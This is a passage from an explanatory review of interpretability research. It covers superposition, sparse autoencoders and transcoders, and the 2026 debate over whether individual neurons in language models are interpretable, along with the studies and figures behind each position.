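The pentagon's failures come from features being active at the same time, as do failures in much wider layers. Suppose a layer stores n features, at most k of which are active on any input. Shi and colleagues report that if one fixed linear map must read all the features to within a set error, the layer's width has to grow nearly as fast as k². A decoder that searches separately for each input, looking for a sparse set of features that could have produced the activation, can succeed with a width of about k log(n/k). Doubling k therefore roughly quadruples the width needed for the linear map, but only about doubles it for the search.

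In both cases the total number of features matters only through its logarithm, so a layer can have directions for a very large number of features as long as few of them are active together. These guarantees cover every possible combination of k features, whereas a trained network only has to do well on the combinations that occur. They also apply only to storing features, and computing new ones takes more width. For some families of logical tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute any task in the family needs a width of at least roughly the square root of the number of outputs, while storing those outputs takes a width that grows only with the logarithm of their number.

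A network might also leave features out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes full representation in the toy model from partial representation, where features overlap and some are still left out. The toy model's features are also independent of one another, unlike real ones. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained similar models on twelve features correlated in a cycle, like the months of the year. The linear models arranged the features in a circle. Models with a ReLU switched from the circle to opposite pairs once they had six or more dimensions, and with twelve dimensions each feature had its own perpendicular direction. The pentagons and pairs thus depend on the data and the model's width, and Elhage and colleagues themselves suspected that much of this tidy geometry was peculiar to their model.

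Neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, even in a network without superposition. For example, if a network stores two features in perpendicular directions at 45° to the axes of its two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, although the directions don't overlap and there are no more features than dimensions. The large number of polysemantic neurons in large models, which is the usual evidence that these models use superposition, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

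Training can also favour polysemantic neurons because responding to several features can give a lower average loss than responding to one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts that feature's word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it responds to two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

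The more direct evidence from language models is suggestive. Shi and colleagues describe a study of the Pythia models in which individual neurons responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases, but the sum of three neurons picked out the compound almost perfectly. Superposition would produce this pattern, but the study did not try to show that there were more features than neurons. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models, and by late 2026 some researchers were arguing that it was a misdiagnosis.

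### Training a sparse autoencoder

In the toy model, we can read the feature directions off W, but in a trained language model nobody knows the directions, how many there are, or which are active on a given input. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains that it might still be possible to recover them, because superposition only improves performance if features are sparse. Researchers can therefore look for a set of directions that can rebuild every activation using only a few directions at a time. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and neuroscientists had worked on it in the 1990s.

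A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a fast approximate way of solving it. In the standard version, researchers proceed as follows.

1. They choose one place in the language model, such as the residual stream halfway through, run the model on a large amount of text, and record the activation x at each token. The model's own weights stay fixed.
2. An encoder calculates a strength for each dictionary element: fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ). Here eᵢ is a vector that the encoder learns and bᵢ is usually low enough to keep the element at zero unless x points clearly in the right direction.
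3. A decoder multiplies each element's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction: x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where c is a constant vector.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖ as small as possible on average. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity, which pushes most strengths to zero.
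5. Researchers then inspect the elements. They collect the passages that activate an element strongly and weakly, see which output words it makes more likely, and write a description, or have a language model write one. They can also ablate the element and check whether the predictions change as the description implies.

The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction vector to match.

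Researchers must choose λ and the number of elements. A higher λ gives fewer active elements and a worse reconstruction. To undo superposition, the dictionary needs more elements than there are dimensions, but the method doesn't determine the right number. Shi and colleagues mention that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, came with a warning that 30 million elements would not be evidence of 30 million features.

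Researchers train an SAE without giving it the correct features. They use a loss that rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, and hope that the model's own features minimise it. The pentagon shows how this can fail. When the features at 0° and 144° are both active, the activation lies exactly along the direction at 72°. Representing it with the single element at 72° incurs a penalty of 0.62λ, while using the two true features incurs 2λ, so training favours the wrong element.

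Bricken and colleagues tried more powerful methods of dictionary learning before settling on SAEs. They chose SAEs partly because SAEs can handle very large datasets, and partly because they worried that stronger methods might find features the model cannot access. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, much like the first half of an MLP layer, so if the encoder can extract a feature, the model probably could too. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show that the model does extract the feature.

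### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

*Towards Monosemanticity* applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of these neurons responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues chose such a small model partly because the MLP's activations affect its outputs almost linearly, which makes each dictionary element's effect on the next word easy to calculate. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 elements, and studied one with 4,096 elements in detail.

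Their most thorough example is an element for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the element is active. That share rises from 25 per cent where the element is barely active to 98 per cent where its activation is above 5. When the researchers ablated the element, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, because the SAE was trained only on activations and had no information about their effect on the output.

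Examining neurons one at a time would not have revealed this feature. Its direction draws substantially on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity matches it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and fitted an SAE to it, they found an element whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the original. This suggests that the element didn't arise by chance in one training run. However, both models were trained on the same text, so a shared pattern in the data could produce a similar match.

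The element does not cover all Arabic text. In one sample it missed the prefix "al-", the equivalent of "the", and a different element was active there instead. Bricken and colleagues also said they had picked examples that were easy to analyse, because a computer can recognise Arabic script or strings of DNA letters without judging their meaning. They had found no satisfactory single measure of whether an SAE was working, and relied on a mixture of reconstruction error, how often elements were active, tests on toy models and their own reading of the elements.

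Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs on activations from the residual stream at the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features.

| Elements in the dictionary | Share that never activated on 10 million tokens |
|---|---|
| about 1 million | 2% |
| about 4 million | 35% |
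| about 34 million | 65% |

In all three SAEs, an average of fewer than 300 elements were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The loss fell predictably as Templeton and colleagues used more computing power. They found elements that responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, even though they had trained the SAEs only on text. They also identified elements that might be relevant to safety, including ones for deception and for security vulnerabilities in code, but cautioned that a model can have a feature for lies without tending to lie.

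About two thirds of the largest dictionary was dead, leaving roughly 12 million working elements, far fewer than the 30 million-plus features Amodei cited. The working elements also covered only part of the model's knowledge. In Anthropic's 2024 notes, Olah wrote that the SAE had elements for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. He guessed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, and so that there were at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found. He called these rare features a possible "dark matter" of neural networks, because dictionary learning may never have enough examples to find them.

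### Later designs and current practice

The penalty on strengths makes an SAE systematically underestimate the strength of even a correctly identified feature. For one isolated element with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of a, the SAE minimises (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. Gated SAEs reduce the problem by separating the decision about whether an element is active from the estimate of how strong it is. JumpReLU SAEs give each element a threshold and penalise the number of active elements rather than their strengths. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest elements.

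Later work also reduced the number of dead elements. According to Shi and colleagues, up to 90 per cent of the elements in large TopK dictionaries died without countermeasures. An improved training method reduced this to 7 per cent in a dictionary of 16 million elements for GPT-4. Training at this scale takes a lot of computing power. Producing the more than 400 SAEs in Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

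By 2026, researchers were using SAEs to investigate particular conversations as well as to try to catalogue a whole model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how the company's researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, look for important active elements, such as ones for distress or for awareness of being evaluated, and then monitor other transcripts for the same elements. This is unwieldy because an SAE gives a separate list of elements for every token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations or more, and because many elements concern syntax or exact wording that has no bearing on safety. Other methods also do better than SAEs on some practical tasks.

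One response is to average the residual stream over each turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages. Researchers tried this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. In one exchange, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answers 95. The most active elements of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had an element for incorrect answers to number puzzles. In this test, averaging gave a better summary of a turn but lost detail that identifies the text. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which list of elements described a turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged list 77 per cent of the time. When it had to pick the right turn from ten using only the list, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time with the turn-averaged elements and 95 per cent with the ordinary ones.

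### Transcoders

An SAE describes the features present at one point in a model, but not how a layer turns one set of features into the next. Researchers could train one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, but to connect the two sets of features, they would have to trace each influence through the layer's neurons, and the strength of every connection would change from input to input.

A transcoder replaces an MLP layer, taking the same input and learning to predict the layer's output. It has an encoder, a sparse set of elements and a decoder like those of an SAE. Its training differs mainly in that it minimises the difference between its output and the MLP's output, rather than between its output and its own input.

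This makes connections between layers easier to calculate. Suppose that element i in an early transcoder has strength zᵢ and output direction dᵢ, and that element j in a later transcoder has input vector eⱼ. Because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, the direct contribution of element i to element j is

zᵢ × (dᵢ·eⱼ).

Only zᵢ depends on the input. The other factor is a fixed number that researchers can calculate once from the transcoders' weights, so it serves as a connection in a circuit diagram. It describes the transcoders, though, and applies to the original model only as far as they approximate it well. The formula also ignores attention, or treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it cannot explain why the model moved information from one token to another.

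It isn't clear whether transcoders are more or less accurate than SAEs. Shi and colleagues report that the team that introduced transcoders found them as good or better on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, whereas the Gemma Scope team found them strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Both teams say differences in tuning might be responsible. A later variant, the cross-layer transcoder, lets an element read from one layer and contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a feature that persists through the model does not need a new element in every layer.

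### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly, and the difference, x − x̂, is its reconstruction error. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstruction explains at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 per cent remains in the error, and none of the SAE's elements describes it.

Larger dictionaries leave less of the activation unexplained, but there seems to be a limit. For SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance with the formula 0.186 + 2.708n^(−0.317), where n is the number of elements. By that formula, going from about 16,000 elements to about a million reduces the share from 31 to 22 per cent, and no dictionary of this kind would get it below about 19 per cent. The 19 per cent limit is an extrapolation, and a better method might do better. The size of the errors is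 highly predictable from the activation itself, and larger SAEs mostly have large errors on the same passages as smaller ones. Some of the unexplained part may be rare features, and some may be structure that does not suit a sparse sum of directions, such as features that are nearly always active or that lie along a curve.

The share of variance explained is also a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour an SAE has captured. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that had 593 elements in a cluster around one direction with very high variance. For tokens after the first, replacing the model's values along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the output. An SAE trained partly to preserve the model's output had only two elements there.

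In experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, by contrast, a component that held only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance in a set of concept vectors had most of the effect on the model's output. When they swapped this component for another concept's, that concept appeared among the model's top five answers 59 per cent of the time. Swapping everything else instead produced that result only 5 per cent of the time. So a missing 35 per cent of the variance might have almost no effect on the output, or it might include the part with the largest effect.

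A more relevant test is to replace the real activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Researchers usually report the "loss recovered", which compares the resulting increase in loss with the increase from ablating the activation entirely. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0, and it rises to 3.2 with the reconstruction and to 5.0 when researchers set the activation to zero. The SAE has then recovered (5.0 − 3.2)/(5.0 − 3.0), or 90 per cent. If they had instead replaced the activation with its average value, and the loss had been 3.8, the same SAE would have scored 75 per cent. Shi and colleagues note that published studies use both methods, so their scores are not comparable. An SAE can also score highly even if its reconstruction raises the loss substantially, because ablating a whole layer's activations raises the loss so much that almost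 any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

How much performance a model loses therefore depends on the model, the layer and the SAE, including what the SAE is trained to preserve. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output as well as later activations caused less than 45 per cent of the loss increase caused by ordinary SAEs at the same level of sparsity. However, an SAE trained to preserve only the output found different elements when researchers repeated the training, and it could produce the right output through different computations from those of the original model.

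In circuit diagrams, researchers usually keep the error as an extra part with no description, to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The model often cannot do without it. In a study of how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects, removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. With a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million elements on an 18-layer model, 39 per cent of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, passed through error terms. With separate transcoders for each layer and the same total number of elements, the figure was 63 per cent.

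Even a small reconstruction error would not prove that an SAE had found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, so they knew the true features, and trained SAEs with 3,200 elements on them. When all the features were equally common, two standard kinds of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance, slightly more than the minimum reported for Claude 3 Sonnet, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. Another kind, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions under the same conditions. Real models may be easier or harder than this artificial case, but without a list of true directions to compare with, researchers cannot tell from accurate reconstruction whether an SAE has found them.

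## Neurons and weights as the parts

A model's neurons and weights are already a list of parts, which researchers can use without training a second network. Describing a layer by its neurons leaves no reconstruction error, because their activations are exactly what the layer computes. If people could interpret neurons, recovering a model's parts would be a much smaller problem than the work on dictionaries suggests. Between 2020 and 2023, most of the field decided that they could not. In 2026 several researchers reconsidered that conclusion, while others looked for parts in the weights.

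### Why researchers left neurons

The best-known reason to doubt that individual neurons are the right parts is a neuron in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. A circuit in the same network seemed to explain such neurons. One layer had a clear car detector, and in the next layer the car signal appeared to spread over neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as superposition. If they were right, a neuron's responses would be an arbitrary mixture of things that seldom occur together, and studying them would reveal little about how the network works.

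Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored descriptions of individual neurons in a one-layer transformer on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI team had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2, then predict each neuron's activations from its description. By the team's most generous measure, about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable.

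These scores depend on the quality of the descriptions as well as on the neurons. A neuron with a simple role would score badly if its description were based on the wrong evidence, for instance only on the words before a token when the neuron helps to predict the word after it.

### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the narrower belief that a circuit made of neurons has to be much larger than one made of SAE elements. Their task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

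To choose the circuit, they gave every neuron a score for its influence on the preference for the right verb and kept the neurons with the highest scores. They then set all the other neurons to their average activation over the dataset. If m is the model's preference for the right form of the verb over the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

(m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the whole model − m with everything ablated).

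Suppose the whole model scores "have" 4 points above the alternative, and the fully ablated model scores the two equally. A circuit that keeps 3.8 points of that gap has a faithfulness of 0.95. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit, which should remove the gap.

About 200 neurons were enough to get a nearly perfect result on both tests, matching the SAE circuits. This is a tiny fraction of the candidates, because Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons and Arora and colleagues counted each neuron separately at each token position.

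Arora and colleagues attribute the neurons' poor performance in earlier comparisons to two choices. The first was using the MLP layer's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream, rather than the activations of the neurons inside the layer. Switching to the activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. This makes sense because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately but not on each entry of the output. The second choice, the method of scoring influence, accounted for the rest of the gap. The usual method averages a noisy gradient over several steps between two inputs. Arora and colleagues instead used a method that treats the model's nonlinear operations as fixed for a given input, so a single backward pass gives the score.

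The comparison, if anything, favored the SAEs, since the circuits could include an SAE's error term as a part. But even though the circuit is small, its 200 neurons could control the verb without any of them having a role that a person could describe. Arora and colleagues offer some evidence on this from a second task, in which the model must identify the state a city is in and then name that state's capital. They found small sets of neurons that encoded the intermediate steps, such as the state, and changed the model's answer by steering them.

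### The claim that networks are already clean

The wider dispute began in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding examples. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, so this was partly a retraction. He still calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata objects to the claim that InceptionV1 hides a car signal among its dog neurons, because nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons. Superposition is useful to a network only if later neurons can recover the stored signals. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind. MIT Technology Review reports that he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

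Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the retrained one. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for cars of many kinds, while a larger one had separate neurons for different cars. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated things to share them, the smallest networks should instead have had the most incoherent neurons.

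This is good evidence that InceptionV1's messiness had ordinary causes, but weaker evidence about language models. An image classifier like this only has to sort pictures into a thousand classes, and coarse categories are enough to do that passably, while a language model that merged Oslo with Bergen would get facts wrong. Not every study of image models agrees with Cammarata. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, a much older classifier, with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete explanations that were also easier to understand. But AlexNet lacks the later architectural improvements, so both results could be right.

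For language models, Cammarata relies on audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Unlike the simple kind, neurons in most recent models compute two weighted sums of their input. Each neuron passes one sum (the gate) through a smooth nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other sum. If the gate sum is 2 and the other sum is 3, the activation is about 5.3. If the other sum is −3, the activation is about −5.3. The neuron then adds the activation times a fixed output vector to the residual stream, so a negative activation adds the opposite of what a positive one does. Cammarata therefore counts the positive and negative sides, or poles, separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results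 for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Cammarata explains most of the offshoots by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses from old ones as training proceeds. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step followed from the one before, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it mixes unrelated things. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still gives messy deep layers, the least readable neurons he could find had spread to neighbouring concepts in the same way.

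If Cammarata is right about recursive generalization, each of a neuron's responses has a reason that researchers can find by watching the neuron during training. Under superposition, many concepts share a neuron only because they don't interfere with each other. People can link almost any two concepts through a chain of small, sensible steps, so in a fair test, raters would also look for links between concepts paired at random. If they found plausible links between most of those pairs, a plausible link between a neuron's concepts would be weak evidence for recursive generalization. Watching the steps occur in order during training is better evidence, because the order doesn't depend on the raters' ingenuity.

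Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Given the evidence available in October, this criticism was harsh on the InceptionV1 experiments but fair about the language models, for which Cammarata had given only preliminary percentages and promised a technical paper.

### Ablating, sorting and predicting neurons

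That paper appeared in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

Tigges and colleagues first asked how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Someone explaining a neuron can therefore mostly ignore its weak activations, which are also the hardest to describe. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top or bottom 3 per cent of its range.

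Whether a 2.9 per cent increase in loss matters depends on how it is spread across tokens. In a model with a loss of 2.0, the increase averages 0.058 per token. Spread evenly, it makes the right next token about 6 per cent less likely everywhere, which hardly matters. If it all fell on one token in a hundred, the right token would become about 330 times less likely there. The average is the same in both cases, but someone looking for rare bad behaviour would care a great deal about the second.

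They then traced which earlier neurons drove each of a neuron's activations and which later neurons used its output, and grouped activations with similar connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This is a better way to count a neuron's functions than looking for a common theme in the texts that activate it, because it depends on how the model uses the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

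Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, and tested the descriptions on another model that acted as a judge.

- Given a description, the judge could tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
- The judge also estimated the neuron's activation at each token. When researchers ablated the neuron and put these estimates in its place, they undid 73 per cent of the damage that they counted as restorable, in passages where the neuron was highly active.
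- Agents used descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 per cent figure is the easiest to achieve, although it sounds the most impressive. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado only has to notice mentions of Colorado, which are rare in random text. The test doesn't show whether the judge could tell Colorado from Utah. The second and third tests are much harder to pass with a vague description, and together they are a large improvement on 2023, but they mainly provide evidence about strong activations.

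testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts these results depend on. Interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour that nobody expected, so an explanation that works on ordinary documents may be least reliable where people need it most. The post suggests testing neurons on gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. This seems right, and it applies equally to SAEs, whose elements depend on the text that researchers trained them on.

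### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Like Tigges and colleagues, Shone and Dunlap (2026) think that researchers focused too much on what makes neurons fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, they concentrate on what each neuron contributes to the output and answer three objections to treating neurons as the parts of a network.

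A single neuron can fire on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has the same effect in both cases, which is to make the word "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the Jacobian lens to translate output vectors into words, and found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

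Another objection is that each layer may represent a concept differently, so researchers would have to interpret every layer separately. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

The last objection is that models spread a fact over many neurons, so no single neuron contains it. Shone and Dunlap agree that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they also try using neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models.

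Judging the John neuron by its outputs gives a true and simple explanation of why the model wrote "John". But the neuron is useless alone as an alert for password cracking, because it is just as active in a Bible class. The neuron is one vehicle, and researchers count one content if they consider its effects or two if they consider its causes.

### What counts as one job

The estimate of 90 per cent therefore depends on some choices, several of which Cammarata discusses himself. It makes a big difference how many of a neuron's weak activations are included. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Anyone who counts these as separate concepts, or who treats similar idioms in two languages as different concepts, will find fewer neurons that respond to only one.

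Errors in the tools can also make a neuron seem less coherent than it is. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's responses seemed unrelated because the software looked only at the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat". When Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 per cent of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. He thinks that no single score matters much, and that he would have left the score out if early readers had not wanted a rough number.

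He is right that it hardly matters whether hats and Trump are one thing or two. The threshold for weak activations matters more, because there are so many of them. The 90 per cent is also hard to compare with the scores from 2023, since the models, the tools and the standard for success have all changed. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gets a very different result for an older model, GPT-2. It names 27 neurons that a person can read individually, which route information. It classes about 3,040 others as entangled and recommends SAEs for them. Neurons in newer models may be easier to interpret than those in GPT-2, or the paper may set a stricter standard.

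Tigges and colleagues' figure of 2.9 per cent comes from one model and one way of choosing neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) instead fixed the permitted increase in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stay within that limit. It covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models, those without separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of neurons needed rose with model size in every family.

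| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so even a much smaller share of its neurons is a much larger number of neurons.

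The study also counted the neurons in Goodfire's own test model again. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent, but had left intact an additional expert that processes every token. When that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs only 12 per cent. Both figures are still low, but not as low as the original result suggests.

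Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router had sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. If the tokens that reach a neuron are already alike, the neuron can appear to have one job without being very selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is involved.

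The newer study needed 286,000 neurons per token, compared with Arora and colleagues' 200, because its test was stricter. Arora and colleagues' circuit only had to preserve the choice between two forms of a verb, and the neurons outside it kept their average activations, which still carried whatever the sentences had in common. In the newer study, the neurons had to preserve the model's whole prediction with all the others set to zero.

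These numbers cast more doubt on assembly than on readability. Even if every one of the 286,000 neurons had a clear description, the list would be far too long to read. MIT Technology Review reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, put researchers' understanding of the inner workings of the best models at less than 0.01 per cent and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because knowing what most neurons respond to is a small part of knowing how they produce an answer together. Cammarata told the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly.

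### Crowded stream, uncrowded neurons

Even if neurons are readable, models may still use superposition elsewhere. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream of a typical well-trained model but not in its MLP neurons.

One reason is that the stream needs much more compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream has 4,096 entries, and about 459,000 neurons add their output vectors to it, or 112 for every entry. Those vectors cannot all be perpendicular, even if the neurons are clean. There is more room inside an MLP layer. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit to the network.

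This would explain why both sides have good evidence. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, where Linsefors also expects overlapping directions, while Tigges and colleagues studied neurons. The two lines of work conflict over the SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained on MLP neurons, in which Arabic script had an element but no neuron of its own. Cammarata's account of small networks fits this case fairly well, since the small model had a neuron for a mixture of non-English languages but represented Arabic only in a combination of neurons. Even if this account is right, that combination is still the best representation of Arabic in that model.

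Shone and Dunlap's work on recall suggests that a model could store more facts than it has neurons, even if its MLP layers do not use superposition. If each fact depends on several neurons for related concepts, the same neurons can serve many facts in different combinations, just as a few hundred letters and syllables can spell all the words in a dictionary.

### Finding parts in the weights

In 2025, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues argued that any method that looks only at the activations in one layer can find structure in them without finding the parts that the model uses, because the model uses them elsewhere in the network. This objection applies to both SAEs and neurons.

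Suppose that every picture shows one shape, which is red or blue and is a square or a circle. A network represents red, blue, square and circle by four perpendicular directions of length 1, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A red square produces the activation d(red) + d(square). An SAE with an element for each of the four properties reconstructs this perfectly with two active elements, at a penalty of 2λ. Another SAE has elements for "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle". It reconstructs every activation just as well with one active element, and because the combined vector has a length of √2, the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, although no part of the network treats red squares as a unit. The weights of later layers would show which dictionary matches the network, but SAE training does not use them.

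One reply is that a person who learns that the model represents a red square has learnt something true and useful, even if the model builds that representation from two parts. This is enough for many purposes, such as monitoring, but not for predicting what will happen when the network first sees a green square.

Neurons cannot fail in quite the same way, because they don't have to be learned and they describe the activations perfectly. But a perfect description can still divide a computation into the wrong parts, just as a list of every pixel describes a photograph perfectly without separating the dog from the sofa. Tigges and colleagues partly answer this objection by defining a neuron's modes in terms of its connections to other neurons.

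Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into parts. In its first version, from early 2025, each part was as large as the network's full set of weights, so the method took a lot of compute. Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced later that year, uses much smaller parts.

1. Researchers write each weight matrix W as a sum of many simple matrices, W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ. Part c reads how far the incoming vector x points along v_c and writes that amount along u_c, so it contributes u_c(v_c·x). Training adjusts the parts while requiring that they add up to the original weights.
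2. For each input, a small helper network gives every part an importance g_c between 0 and 1.
3. The researchers multiply each part by g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c, where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays as it is. A part with an importance of 0 gets a random strength anywhere from nothing to full.
4. Training rewards the altered network for matching the original network's output, and rewards the helper network for calling as few parts important as possible.
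5. Parts that are never important drop out, and researchers can group those that always act together.

The random strengths help prevent the method from inventing parts that cancel each other. Suppose it produced two parts, A and −A. The network would work whether both were present or both were absent, so a test that only switched them off together would miss them. With random strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, a remainder of 0.7A disturbs the output, so training discourages such pairs.

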